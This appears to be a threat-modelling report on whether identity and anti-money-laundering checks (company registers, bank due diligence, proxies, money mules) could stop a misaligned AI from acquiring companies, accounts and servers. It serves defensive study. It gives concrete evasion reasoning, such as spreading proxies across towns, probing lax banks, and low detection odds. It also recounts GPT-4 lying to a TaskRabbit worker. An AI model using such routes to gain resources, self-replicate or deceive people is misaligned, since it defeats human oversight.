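Routine checks may still keep out an AI. If every customer has to produce the owner's passport and prove that it is theirs, it matters little whether the bank can recognise a suspicious customer, but it matters how often the checks omit this requirement. The text of the 2021 draft gives no overall rate for banks. The nearest figures are in the 2022 paper, which pools the second round with emails that asked company-formation firms for corporate accounts. These firms often act as intermediaries with banks. The non-compliance rate is 4% of emails in the paper's text and 7.3% in its table. Both are below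 the 10% for companies alone, so an email asking for an account was apparently less likely to get a non-compliant offer than one asking for a company. These figures don't show how often banks themselves fail to require the owner's passport.

### Whose passport?

The most worrying result for this topic is that when banks and intermediaries did ask for ID, about a third of their replies did not specify that the document had to belong to the company's owner. The passport of the person writing the emails would apparently have been enough.

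That person was a research assistant who represented the company but did not own it, much like an honest human proxy working for an invented investor.

Company-formation firms openly sell a version of this arrangement. They provide nominees, who serve as directors or shareholders on paper, sometimes for hundreds of companies, and may not know what those companies do. *Signatures for Sale*, a World Bank report by Nielson and Sharman, examines how people abuse nominee arrangements to hide who controls a shell company. To find out who controls it, a bank would have to ask how the person with the passport is connected to the company. That is harder to make routine than checking the passport, because there are so many ways to control a company.

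Regulators' inspections point to the same weakness. The plan for the bank experiment, *A Field Experiment on Regulatory Compliance in the Finance Industry* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2020), cites a 2011 review by the UK's financial regulator, in which a third of banks had failed to establish who really owned a corporate account even when the risk of money laundering was very high.

### Between an email and a working account

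An emailed offer may not lead to an account with money in it. The 2020 plan included opening some accounts and wiring money between them, which would have shown how many offers led to working accounts, but the 2021 draft reports only on the emails. Sharman's results from 45 firms suggest that company-formation firms do what their emails say they will. There is less reason to assume this of banks, because the employee who answers an email may not be the one who approves the account, and monitoring continues after the account opens.

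The consultants also never had to pay. Forming a shell company costs a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, so an AI with no bank account would need someone else's card or a firm that took cryptocurrency. The experiments did not test either option.

All of these emails are also at least five years old. Many firms may now send every applicant to an app that scans a document and a face, so no employee decides whether to ask for identification. That would make the 22% and 26% figures too pessimistic, and an AI's chances at those firms would depend more on the error rates that DHS measured.

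Other changes favour the AI. In the first round, the researchers wrote only in English and kept to set texts so that they could compare the answers. Their consultants gave up as soon as a firm told them what it required. An AI could write to each firm in its own language and keep arguing. But firms that now receive a lot of automated email may have stopped answering strangers. A third round with the same emails would show how firms' habits have changed since 2021. To measure what an AI could get, though, researchers would have to let one write the emails and handle the replies.

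## The official record of ownership and anti-money-laundering rules

Company-formation firms were about as careless in the second round of emails as in the first, despite a decade of reform. Since then, Britain has started verifying the identity of company directors, while the United States has exempted nearly all companies from reporting who owns them.

### The United States gives up its ownership register

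Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021 to make it harder to hide behind anonymous shell companies. The states, which register American companies, mostly didn't ask who owned them. The Act required FinCEN to set up a national ownership register, closed to the public. Investigators could search it, and banks could consult it when they checked a corporate customer, if the customer consented.

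Reporting began in January 2024, and FinCEN expected more than 32 million existing companies to file. Lawsuits then repeatedly suspended and revived the deadline. In March 2025 the Treasury issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the US, and in August 2026 it made the exemption permanent. As Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* explains, only certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state still have to report, and they don't have to name American owners. FinCEN estimated in 2025 that about 12,000 companies a year would still have to report, less than one in 2,000 of the number it first expected.

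FinCEN will also delete the information it holds about anyone it reasonably believes to be American, according to the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Sanneh (2026) reports in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* that banks had hoped to use the database for their own customer checks.

The register would have been a weak barrier to a misaligned AI, because companies declared their own owners. It would have been more useful for tracing one. If investigators suspected that a company was a front, they could have searched for its declared owner and found that person's other companies. Banks still have to ask corporate customers about their owners, but each bank holds only its own records. In money-laundering and terrorism cases, FinCEN can send a suspect's name to thousands of financial firms, so investigators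 could still find some of those companies. But this only finds companies that have had an account or made a transaction at one of those firms, and investigators would have to treat an escaped AI as a money-laundering or terrorism case.

### Britain starts checking directors

On 18 November 2025 Companies House, the agency that runs the UK's company register, began requiring directors to prove who they are. Nobody can form a UK company until its directors have done so. Existing directors had until their company's next annual filing, so the last deadlines fell in November 2026. The rule also covers "people with significant control", roughly the British term for beneficial owners.

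Each person passes an identity check once, through a government service or an authorised agent, and receives a personal code to attach to every company role they hold. Companies House had issued 3.81 million codes by the end of March 2026, according to its *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026). Agents had carried out 783,000 of the checks, about one in five.

Many people were late to verify their identity. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) reports, from a freedom-of-information request, that Companies House had sent 983,000 non-compliance letters by May and that 183,000 controlling shareholders were in default. Millions of directors were still unverified ahead of the final deadline of 17 November, according to Law Debenture's *Millions of directors still unverified*, although many had not yet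 reached their own company's deadline.

Most companies had caught up with identity verification by the autumn. Salvador (2026), in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, reports that 12.18 million appointments were verified and 88.1% of companies were compliant on 11 November. Another 11.4% were on a route towards compliance or enforcement. That 11.4% would be about 620,000 companies if the register was the same size as in March.

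These totals count people who passed the check, so it is harder to say how many it has turned away. The closest figure is in Companies House's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026), which says the agency stopped 9,556 applications to form companies, about one for every 85 companies it registered. But it stopped them because they looked suspicious, which isn't the same as failing an identity check.

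The 88.1% compliance rate suggests that honest directors are verifying their identities. Spotlight on Corruption points out that most people on the register are presumably honest anyway, and that the hard part is finding the few who aren't. A human proxy who verifies with a real passport also counts as compliant.

### People who sell their names

Proxies of this kind already exist. In March 2026 Companies House discovered that someone had targeted people in a Northern Irish community on social media, paid them for personal details, and used those details to set up fraudulent companies. The Companies House annual report doesn't state how much these people were paid or whether they knew what the details were for. An AI could make the same sort of offer, since the recruiter didn't need to meet anyone.

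The agency's response is more encouraging. It flagged every application from the affected area for extra checks, and says this ended the immediate risk. Recruiting many people in one place leaves a pattern that software can find. An AI that recruited one person in each of fifty towns would leave much less of a pattern, but it would have to find fifty willing people without a local network to spread the word.

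Careless or dishonest agents are another weakness. Companies House lists complicit authorised agents among the common forms of abuse, and by the end of March its public list showed 56 agents it had removed and 74 it had suspended. In an older case, the High Court shut down three linked firms that had helped register more than 11,000 UK companies, mainly for clients in China, without any AML checks. More than half of those companies have since faced enforcement action, but an AI might have finished with its company before then.

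The new check also does not cover limited partnerships or companies that serve as directors of other companies, and Spotlight on Corruption found that the government had no timetable for including them.

### Small fines for individuals

When someone misses the identity verification deadline, Companies House first sends reminders and a default letter, and imposes penalties if these fail. The penalties so far have varied greatly.

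| Offence | Penalties | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign owner of UK property failed to register, up to March 2026 | 445 | £23 million | About £52,000 |
| Company failed to file its annual confirmation, 2025–26 | 703 | £176,000 | About £250 |
| Directors in the Insolvency Service's first identity-verification cases, September 2026 | 3 | £553 | About £184 |

The government collected less than the first row suggests. By March 2026 Companies House had reversed, waived or written off 144 of the 445 penalties. In 2025–26 it imposed one new penalty on a foreign property owner and reversed 19. Some of these cancellations reflect success, since the agency may write off a penalty after the owner registers.

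The third row comes from the Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026). The three directors paid fines of £166, £307 and £80, plus costs. One had verified her identity months before the hearing. They had been slow with paperwork, so small fines were reasonable, but fines of this size would do little to deter a paid proxy.

Suppose somebody offers a proxy £500 to lend their name, and the proxy expects a one-in-ten chance of a £2,000 penalty, the most that Companies House can impose itself. The expected cost is £200, so the offer still looks attractive. Prosecution for a false filing could lead to a much heavier penalty, including prison in a serious case, but that threat deters the proxy only if they believe somebody will investigate.

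Foreign entities that own UK property face a better-designed penalty, because it doesn't depend on collecting a fine. Until they register, they can't easily sell, lease or borrow against the property. More than 33,000 have registered. Cutting off access to a bank account or servers would also work on an AI that needs them, but land is much easier to find than a cryptocurrency wallet.

### The European Union's single rulebook

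The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, adopted in 2024, will apply directly in every member state from 10 July 2027. Until now the EU has mostly used directives, which each country turns into its own law, so the details of customer checks differ across the bloc.

The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation sets the ownership threshold at 25% or more, and lets the European Commission lower it to as little as 15% for riskier types of company. It extends customer checks to more businesses, including most crypto firms, dealers in luxury goods and, from 2029, professional football clubs. Crypto firms may not offer anonymous accounts or handle coins designed to hide who is paying whom, but people may still hold cryptocurrency in their own wallets. The regulation doesn't cover ordinary compute providers, so an AI renting servers would face no new check.

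A companion directive requires the authorities that run the ownership registers to verify the information in them, and gives those authorities power to inspect companies' premises. Journalists and campaigners will have to show a legitimate interest to get access, after an EU court struck down general public access in 2022.

The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority, in Frankfurt, began work in July 2025. From 2028 it will directly supervise about 40 of the riskiest financial firms that operate across borders, and it will coordinate the national supervisors who oversee the rest. This addresses a weakness seen at Denmark's Danske Bank. Around €200 billion, much of it suspicious, passed through the bank's small Estonian branch between 2007 and 2015, while the Danish and Estonian supervisors each relied partly on the other. A central authority makes it harder for illicit money to enter the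 European banking system through one lax country. But it does nothing about lax countries outside the EU, and most firms will still answer to the same national supervisors.

### What FATF's inspectors find

FATF grades countries on technical compliance, which is whether they have the right laws, and on effectiveness, which is whether those laws work. It has graded effectiveness since 2013, as low, moderate, substantial or high.

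The gap between law and practice is wide for company ownership. FATF (2022) reviewed the results for 120 countries and found that 52% had adequate laws on ownership transparency, but only 9%, or about 11 countries, were substantially effective at achieving it. Supervisors were effective in just 10% of countries, and 97% of countries scored low or moderate on prevention by private firms, which includes customer checks. FATF complained that many countries take a "tick box" approach to passing laws.

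Even well-run countries can have weak ownership transparency. ACAMS's *Beneficial ownership gaps mar Italy's otherwise solid FATF scorecard* reports that Italy scored substantial on eight of the 11 measures of effectiveness but only moderate on the other three, including corporate transparency.

The United States shows how little a grade for laws can mean. GRIP reported that FATF upgraded it to "largely compliant" on company ownership because of a new reporting rule, and the Treasury then exempted almost everyone the rule covered. FATF sent inspectors back in March 2026 (FATF, 2026). They rated the US low on ownership transparency, as they had in 2016, and placed it in enhanced follow-up, which requires more frequent reporting to FATF (Pycraft, 2026, *FATF US evaluation 2026*). *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the inspectors also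 found gaps in the regulation of professionals outside finance, a group that would include many of the people who set up companies for others.

These grades deserve some caution. In the first email experiment, FATF's ratings of countries' laws barely predicted which firms would ask for a passport. Effectiveness ratings should do better because they are meant to measure results, but they still depend on inspectors' judgement, interviews, and whatever statistics a government can produce. A difference like that between 9% and 15% is too small to rely on. The broad finding that most countries' laws are much better than their practice is consistent with the experimental results.

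### How accurate are the registers?

Outside researchers have found many errors in ownership registers. In *The Companies We Keep* (2018), the campaign group Global Witness reported that the UK's ownership data listed about 4,000 beneficial owners under the age of two, including one who had not yet been born. A simple software rule would have caught these errors, which suggested that nobody was checking the data.

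Gaps that the law allows are a bigger problem. In *Catch me if you can*, Advani, Poux and colleagues (2023) examined the register of foreign companies that own property in England and Wales. For about 71% of the properties, information on the beneficial owners was missing or not public. Most of these cases were legal. For example, many owners held property through trusts, and the register didn't publish the details. Stricter enforcement would therefore have filled only a small part of the gap.

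In the year to March 2026, Companies House removed 119,000 officers' addresses and 22,900 inaccurate or misleading documents, and redacted 77,900 incorporation documents that used someone's personal details without consent. In November, its *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reported that identity verification had led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data.

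None of these numbers measures the register's error rate. The agency finds errors through complaints, automated flags and people updating their own records, so a rising total could mean that the register is getting worse or that staff are looking harder. A more useful audit would pick perhaps 1,000 companies at random and investigate who really controls each one. If 50 had a false owner on the register, the true rate would probably be between about 4% and 7%. It would also be the only one of these exercises likely to find proxies, whose names, addresses and dates of birth are all correct.

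### TD Bank

Banks face much larger penalties than directors do. In October 2024 the US arm of Canada's TD Bank pleaded guilty to AML offences and agreed to pay about $3.1 billion to the Justice Department and financial regulators. It was the first US bank to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money. A regulator also capped the size of its US retail bank.

The bank failed mainly at monitoring transactions. The Justice Department found that from January 2018 to April 2024 the bank's systems didn't monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion. The unmonitored payments included most cheques and all domestic transfers through the network that Americans use for wages and bills.

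Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023. One moved over $470 million, much of it as cash paid into accounts in other people's names. It gave bank employees gift cards worth about $57,000, or 12 cents for every $1,000 it moved. In another network, five employees helped open accounts and issue bank cards, which the launderers used to withdraw about $39 million in Colombia.

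Monitoring is also the main hope of catching an AI's human proxy after the account opens, but TD Bank, one of the largest banks in the US, lacked most of it for six years. The launderers who used TD Bank were far more conspicuous than an AI would need to be. They brought in huge amounts of cash, and some employees noticed and joked about it. A small company that receives consulting fees and pays for servers would show staff nothing so unusual, and many of its payments would have gone through channels that the bank didn't monitor.

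This is only one bank, and prosecutors chose it because it was bad. Other banks will have noticed that the penalty was more than four times the amount the three networks moved. But the bank underfunded its controls for years before paying the penalty, so executives elsewhere may still gamble that nobody will catch them during their tenure.

### How much criminal money do authorities recover?

Ronald Pol, a researcher in New Zealand, makes the best-known case that the whole system fails. In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), he estimates that AML policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and that firms spend more than a hundred times as much on compliance as authorities recover from criminals.

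His calculation is a simple division. Criminals make something like $3 trillion a year worldwide, authorities confiscate something like $3 billion, and

3 billion / 3 trillion = 0.1%

Other estimates use different numbers but come out similarly low.

| Source | Share recovered | Method |
|---|---|---|
| UN Office on Drugs and Crime, 2011 | Under 1%, probably about 0.2% | Seizures divided by an estimate of all money laundered, which pools older studies |
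| Europol, 2016 | 1.1% confiscated, 2.2% frozen | EU countries' own records, divided by an estimated €110 billion of criminal revenue a year |
| Pol, 2020 | Under 0.1% | Worldwide confiscations divided by worldwide criminal proceeds |
| FATF, 2022 | "Only a tiny fraction" | Review of country evaluations, with no percentage |

More recently, The Royal Gazette cited an estimate by Interpol and the UN drugs office that authorities confiscate less than 1% of criminal proceeds. The newspaper gave no method for the estimate, which may come from the UN's 2011 work. If so, the agreement between these sources is weaker evidence than it appears.

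Criminals don't report what they earn, so criminal income is the weakest part of every estimate of the share recovered. The UN put that income at 3.6% of world output, with a range from 2.3% to 5.5%. The share recovered is well below 1% at either end of that range. Most confiscations would have to be missing from the authorities' records for the rate to reach even 5%.

Some of the money was also never available to recover. A drug dealer, for example, spends most of their revenue on stock, wages and living expenses. A fairer denominator would be the profits that criminals save, but estimates of those are even worse. On the other hand, some confiscations would have happened without AML rules, such as when police find cash during a raid. Pol's number is probably about right as a recovery rate, but it may not measure failure.

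### Why recovery doesn't measure deterrence

Suppose criminals in some country would earn £1 billion a year if banks made no checks. Anti-money-laundering rules make the money so hard to use that some of them give up, and their earnings fall to £600 million, of which the authorities confiscate £6 million. The rules have cost the criminals £406 million, but the recovery rate is only 1% because it leaves out the £400 million they never earned.

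The 1% figure would be the same if the rules deterred nobody. Levi, Reuter and Halliday (2018) argue in *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* that existing evaluations can't show whether the system reduces crime. To find out, researchers have to compare what people do with and without a rule.

Some comparisons do find an effect. Britain announced its register of foreign property owners in early 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine. Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2023), in *The end of Londongrad?*, found that purchases of UK property by companies based in tax havens then fell relative to those by other foreign companies. Sanctions began at about the same time and may explain some of the fall, but the comparison with other foreign buyers makes them less likely to explain all of it.

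Results from the US are mixed. From 2016 the Treasury required title insurers in some areas to identify the people behind companies that bought expensive homes without a mortgage. *Anonymous Capital Flows and U.S. Housing Markets* (Hundtofte and Rantala, 2018) found that such purchases fell by about 70%. Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi later studied the same policy with more detailed data and found little or no effect. They suggested that buyers may not have worried because nobody was verifying the information or punishing false answers.

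These two studies are useful to compare because the same researchers did both. A foreign company that ignored the British register risked being unable to sell its property, while American buyers had much less reason to expect consequences. Two cases aren't conclusive, but they fit the earlier finding that company-formation firms in tax havens became careful after rich countries threatened to blacklist them.

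Stricter rules for banks can also change behaviour. Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams, in *Drug Money and Bank Lending*, found that after Colombia introduced a tougher anti-money-laundering system for its banks in 2008, deposits fell in towns with a lot of drug trafficking. That suggests traffickers had been using the banks and partly stopped. The new system also hurt people who had nothing to do with drugs, because banks that lost these deposits lent less to small firms in other towns.

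So Pol is right that authorities recover almost nothing, but it doesn't follow that the rules achieve almost nothing, because the threat of exposure can also deter people. That threat is less useful against a misaligned AI, since it would mainly deter the people who help the AI. If ownership rules raise the price of a willing proxy from £500 to £5,000, an AI with plenty of money can still pay, but one that barely covers its server costs may not be able to.

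### How often a failure leads to an investigation

The earlier worked example depended heavily on d, the chance that a failed application ends the whole operation. UK data give a rough idea of how large d might be for companies.

In 2025–26 Companies House stopped 26,797 suspicious filings and referred 231 cases to the Insolvency Service, which investigates corporate misconduct. These referrals led to 19 new investigations, and the High Court wound up five companies. Even if all 231 referrals had started with a stopped filing, fewer than one in 100 stopped filings would have led to a referral, and about one in 1,400 to an investigation.

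That makes 0.5% a more plausible value for d than 5%, and d could easily be lower. In the earlier example, a d of 0.5% gave an AI a 40% chance of getting ten accounts even under the strict check. If d is one in 1,400 (about 0.07%), that chance rises to about 87%.

Enforcement is somewhat better than this suggests. Companies House also shares intelligence with the police and the tax authority, some investigations take more than a year to begin, and one discovery can lead to a broad response, as it did in Northern Ireland. Officials would presumably treat evidence of an AI running its own companies as more urgent than a false address. But they would have to recognise it first, and a stopped filing from an AI would probably look like the other 26,796 stopped filings.

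### Using the records once someone is suspicious

Ownership records are more useful when the suspicion comes from another source. In October 2025 the UK's National Crime Agency led Operation Machinize 2, a crackdown on barbers, vape shops and other high-street businesses that launder money. Companies House traced data linked to illicit companies and helped identify where to act. Officers visited 2,734 premises, arrested 924 people and seized over £10.7 million. The agency estimates that criminals generate at least £12 billion in cash in the UK each year, so the seizures came to about 0.09% of a year's total. Pol could fairly cite that as another example of a low recovery rate, but a recovery rate doesn't count the disruption caused by arrests and closures.

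The new British personal codes should make this kind of tracing easier, because one code links all of a person's roles. Suppose an AI runs 50 companies through five proxies, each the director of ten. If investigators identify one company as a front, they can look up its director and find the other nine. The AI could avoid this by using a different proxy for every company, but then it would need 50 people, any of whom might reveal the scheme.

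The United States is making this kind of tracing harder without adding a stronger check. After FinCEN deletes its records on American owners, an investigator who suspects a company formed in Delaware will have to start with the company's bank, formation agent or tax filings, and may need a court order for some of them.

Delay may be a bigger problem than missing data. The money-laundering networks at TD Bank operated for years before the guilty plea. Such a delay does little harm to a prosecution, because the records and the defendants are still there. But an AI that needs a company for three weeks, to rent servers and copy itself somewhere else, could abandon the company long before anyone reads its file. The records would then lead to a proxy who had received some emails and a payment. That could still help investigators, especially if the proxy kept the emails and the payment came from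 an account the AI was still using.

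## Natural experiments and cases: where activity moves when checks tighten

An AI that one bank rejects can apply to another with weaker checks, or pay someone to pass the check for it. Either response could cancel much of the benefit of a stricter check. Nobody has measured how a misaligned AI would respond, but researchers and courts have recorded what bank customers, internet users and North Korean software workers did when they faced a check.

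### Criminals and lax banks

US banks must file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury when they suspect a customer of money laundering. In *Dirty Money*, Gao, Pacelli and colleagues used county-level counts of these reports to study whether criminals seek out banks that check customers less closely.

A lax bank can file more reports than a strict one if word gets around and it attracts enough extra criminals to outweigh its lower rate of reporting. Suppose a strict bank has 100 criminal customers and reports 60% of them, while a lax bank has 300 and reports 30%. The lax bank files 90 reports to the strict bank's 60, yet it has 210 unreported criminals to the strict bank's 40. Gao and colleagues argue that banks under pressure to raise profits have the most reason to be lax. If criminals do choose lax banks, banks under this pressure could file more reports.

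Counties had more reports when their banks faced more competition, made less profit or held less capital. A one-standard-deviation increase in local banking concentration, which means less competition, was associated with 11% to 16% fewer reports.

Poor counties might have both struggling banks and more crime, so the researchers also used the shale gas boom, which brought unexpected deposits to banks with branches in drilling areas. Reports then fell in other places where those banks had branches, although drilling elsewhere should not have changed local crime. The main result also held after they adjusted for reports from casinos and money-transfer firms, a rough measure of how much crime there was to report.

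Gao and colleagues inferred from the reports that criminals changed banks, but didn't observe it directly. They also didn't estimate how much dirty money would leave the system if every bank became strict. Still, their explanation fits what investigators learned about HSBC, which drug traffickers recommended to one another. An AI might not have contacts who could recommend a bank. It could still find the lax ones by applying to many banks, provided that failed applications did it little harm.

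Failed applications would probably do a misaligned AI little harm. Gao and colleagues cite a survey in which 17 large US banks received 16 million internal alerts in 2017 and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports. About 4% of the reports led to a response from law enforcement, or one for every 625 alerts. Nearly 30% were associated with an account closure, or about one for every 83 alerts. An alert about an existing customer isn't the same as a failed application, but a suspicious customer seems much more likely to lose an account than to draw a response from law enforcement, and a customer who loses an account can apply elsewhere.

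### Adult websites after age-verification laws

Displacement is easier to measure when some websites obey a new rule and others ignore it. In January 2023 Louisiana began requiring adult websites to verify visitors' ages, for example with government ID, and many other states followed. Pornhub, the largest such site, added a check in Louisiana but blocked visitors from nearly all the other states that passed these laws. XVideos, which is based in the Czech Republic, kept admitting visitors without checking their ages.

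*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) compared Google searches in these states with a "synthetic control", an estimate of what searches would have been without the law. The researchers built it from states that had no such law and whose earlier searches had followed similar trends. Over the three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51% lower than the estimate. Searches for XVideos were 48.1% higher, and searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another state, were 23.6% higher. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance, and the results held up when they varied their methods.

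These search figures don't show that nearly everyone moved. Google reports searches for each term relative to that term's own peak, so a 48% rise for one site doesn't cancel a 51% fall for another. People also search for sites without visiting them, or visit them directly. Searches for "porn" rose by 4.3%, which could mean that people wanted more of it or that they were looking for a replacement.

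*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) has better data for this question. It uses browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 American internet users, which included visits made through a VPN. It compares states where Pornhub had just blocked access with states where it hadn't. Time on Pornhub fell by 54%, but time on all adult sites fell by only 8%.

They then followed what happened to every 100 hours that people had been spending on the top 25 sites:

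| What happened | Hours |
|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that ignored the law | 50 |
| Continued on restricted sites, apparently through VPNs | 30 |
| Moved from restricted sites to sites that ignored the law | 10 |
| Stopped | 10 |

So tightening did reduce the total here, though not by much. The panel excluded minors, whom the laws were meant to protect, and the data missed private browsing.

Moving to a laxer provider was one of the smaller ways that activity continued. Of the 100 hours, 50 never met a restriction. Of the 50 that did, about 30 continued through VPNs and about 10 moved to another site. If every site had complied and XVideos users had behaved like Pornhub users, about 60 of the 100 hours would have continued through VPNs and 20 would have stopped. The people who accounted for the other 20 would have had no laxer site to move to, so they would have had to use a VPN or give up.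 Full coverage would therefore have cut the total by between 20% and 40%, instead of 10%.

This suggests that a regulator of compute providers could achieve more by extending the rule to the remaining providers than by making the existing check stricter. But VPNs worked because other places had no such law, so covering every provider in one country would leave the same gap.

The hours that stopped probably belonged mostly to people who didn't care very much. An AI that needs a server to keep running would have a stronger reason to persist, though one that only wants extra computing power to finish a job faster might give up more easily.

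Measures against ordinary crime often displace less of it than sceptics expect. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better lighting and security cameras. It found signs of displacement in 26% of observations, and signs that crime also fell nearby in 27%. Much of this may not carry over to an AI, because a burglar has to travel to a new area and learn its streets, while software can send the same application to another cloud company in seconds.

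### North Koreans with American identities

The best evidence on human proxies comes from the thousands of IT workers North Korea directs to get remote jobs at Western companies. Their position resembles that of an AI looking for paid work. They can do the work over the internet, but they can't turn up as the Americans they claim to be, so they pay people in the United States to help.

Christina Chapman of Arizona was one of those helpers. According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), the scheme used 68 stolen identities to get jobs at 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million. Chapman kept the companies' laptops at home so the work seemed to come from the United States, and federal agents seized more than 90 of them in October 2023. She pleaded guilty, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years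 in prison.

The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a second network, which ran from about 2021 to October 2024. Kejia Wang managed it in the US and supervised at least five other helpers, including Zhenxing Wang. In October 2026 prosecutors announced charges against two more Americans, Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena, over a scheme that allegedly began in 2019 (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*).

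| Case | Identities | US employers | Revenue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | 68 | 309 | Over $17 million | 102 months in prison |
| Wang and Wang | At least 80 | More than 100 | Over $5 million | 108 and 92 months in prison |
| Bostelle and Pena | Number not given | About 70 | Over $3 million | Arrests and indictments |

These employers included Fortune 500 companies and cybersecurity firms, which presumably had better checks than most. Chapman's clients also tried to get jobs at two US government agencies and mostly failed. The IRS doesn't explain why, but government agencies vet their staff more thoroughly than most private employers do, so stricter checks may be the reason.

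These are only the schemes that investigators found. Others may have run for longer, and some may never have started because the people asked to help refused or went to the police.

### More helpers, with fewer laptops each

The schemes have changed as employers and police have become aware of them. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) reports that the workers increasingly pay helpers to avoid improved detection and to hold more jobs at once. Helpers have appeared on camera, attended interviews, and supplied fingerprints and urine samples. The activity has shifted to human proxies, even for checks that seem to require a particular person's body.

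Requiring people to appear in person may work no better. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which it issued jointly with other governments, recommends that online platforms require in-person interviews. But it also warns that these workers increasingly use proxies for interviews and in-person contact.

Tighter enforcement has still made the schemes harder to run. According to the FBI, the schemes now use more homes with fewer laptops in each, so that one raid does less damage. The seizures fit this account. Agents found more than 90 laptops in Chapman's home in 2023. In October 2024 they recovered more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices from eight locations in the Wang case, about nine per location. In September 2026 they raided more than 40 homes in Texas and took 187 laptops and other devices, fewer than five per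 home.

Three sets of raids are weak evidence of a trend, and the totals count different kinds of device. But at the Texas rate, a scheme would need about 20 hosts to keep as many machines as Chapman did alone. The displaced activity continued, but it involved many more people who could make a mistake or talk. It may well recover from the latest raids too, since iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* reports that researchers expect the disruption to be short-lived.

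North Korea has advantages that a lone AI would lack. It can send thousands of trained people, it has been building these networks for years, and it can protect its organisers from arrest. Kejia Wang travelled to China twice to meet people involved in the scheme, one of them a former classmate. An AI would have to build trust through messages and calls. But it could run many copies of itself, which would have no living expenses.

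### Money mules

Criminals have long recruited people on a far larger scale to move money. These recruits, called money mules, let others move funds through their bank accounts, usually for a fee. Europol, the EU's police agency, coordinates a yearly operation against them with banks and national police forces.

| Year | Mules identified | Recruiters identified | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18,351 | 324 | 1,803 |
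| 2023 | 10,759 | 474 | 1,013 |

These numbers depend on how hard the police look, so the fall from 2021 to 2023 doesn't necessarily mean there were fewer mules. But they show that thousands of people will lend an account, or can be tricked into lending one, even though doing so can lead to a criminal record.

Police identified 57 mules for every recruiter in 2021 and 23 in 2023. Each recruiter manages many mules, but recruiters are also harder to find, because the mule's name is on the account while the recruiter may be known only by a username. An AI would be in the recruiter's position, so checks on bank accounts would mostly lead investigators to its mules.

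### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The best-known case of an AI getting a stranger's help with a check comes from an early 2023 test by the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a report on the model's safety, describes the test. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA. The worker asked, half jokingly, whether it was a robot. GPT-4, which had been told to reason out loud, wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and invent an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA.

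Many retellings make the model sound more independent than it was. It couldn't browse the web, so a researcher operated the website for it, and the testers concluded that it was ineffective at acquiring resources and replicating by itself. The exchange is still a useful example of a worker checking a client. The worker suspected the truth, asked directly, and accepted a one-sentence lie. But the favour was tiny, and we can't tell from one worker's response how people would react to a request to open a bank account.

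### RentAHuman

RentAHuman, the marketplace that Mehta and Deshkumar studied, was meant for this kind of hiring. It launched in February 2026 and reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reported more than 11,000 job advertisements.

That number is probably a count of places rather than advertisements. Mehta and Deshkumar's 303 listings offered 12,049 places, because a single listing could ask for hundreds of people. The website's homepage also gave 12,049 as its total number of jobs.

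Much less work was done. Mehta and Deshkumar write that 97.4% of listings were at least partly filled, but they appear to have divided the 295 filled places by the number of listings. Dividing by all 12,049 places gives 2.4%. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no place filled. One of the researchers took a job following an Instagram page and submitted proof, but was never paid. *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that its writer also earned nothing.

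The German newspaper Die Zeit was more sceptical still. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a retelling of its report by a company that sells AI tools, says that a researcher downloaded the website's data and found no bookings on any profile. More than 400,000 of the 500,000 profiles were duplicates. Three people who had said an AI agent hired them admitted that they had approached it themselves, outside the website. The lack of bookings may not contradict the 295 filled places, since the website seems to handle bookings and listings separately.

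AI agents have probably done a little real hiring. Semafor mentions an agent that helped run a convention and paid someone to bring more beer. RentAHuman's profile on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, describes live projects including an AI-managed laundromat, but this is the company's own account and doesn't say how many jobs were completed. The AI-run shop in San Francisco remains a better example of an AI choosing workers.

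The marketplace had plenty of willing workers. The 303 listings attracted 50,953 applications, and half of the listings had at least 29. Prices were low, with a median of $25 per worker. Four of the listings sought someone to stand in for another person, at a median of $60 an hour, and Die Zeit found an offer to buy bank accounts for $200 each. The marketplace lacked clients with real work and money to pay for it. A misaligned AI that had money would probably find applicants quickly, unless workers had learned from experience that such clients don't pay.

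### Are human proxies a bottleneck?

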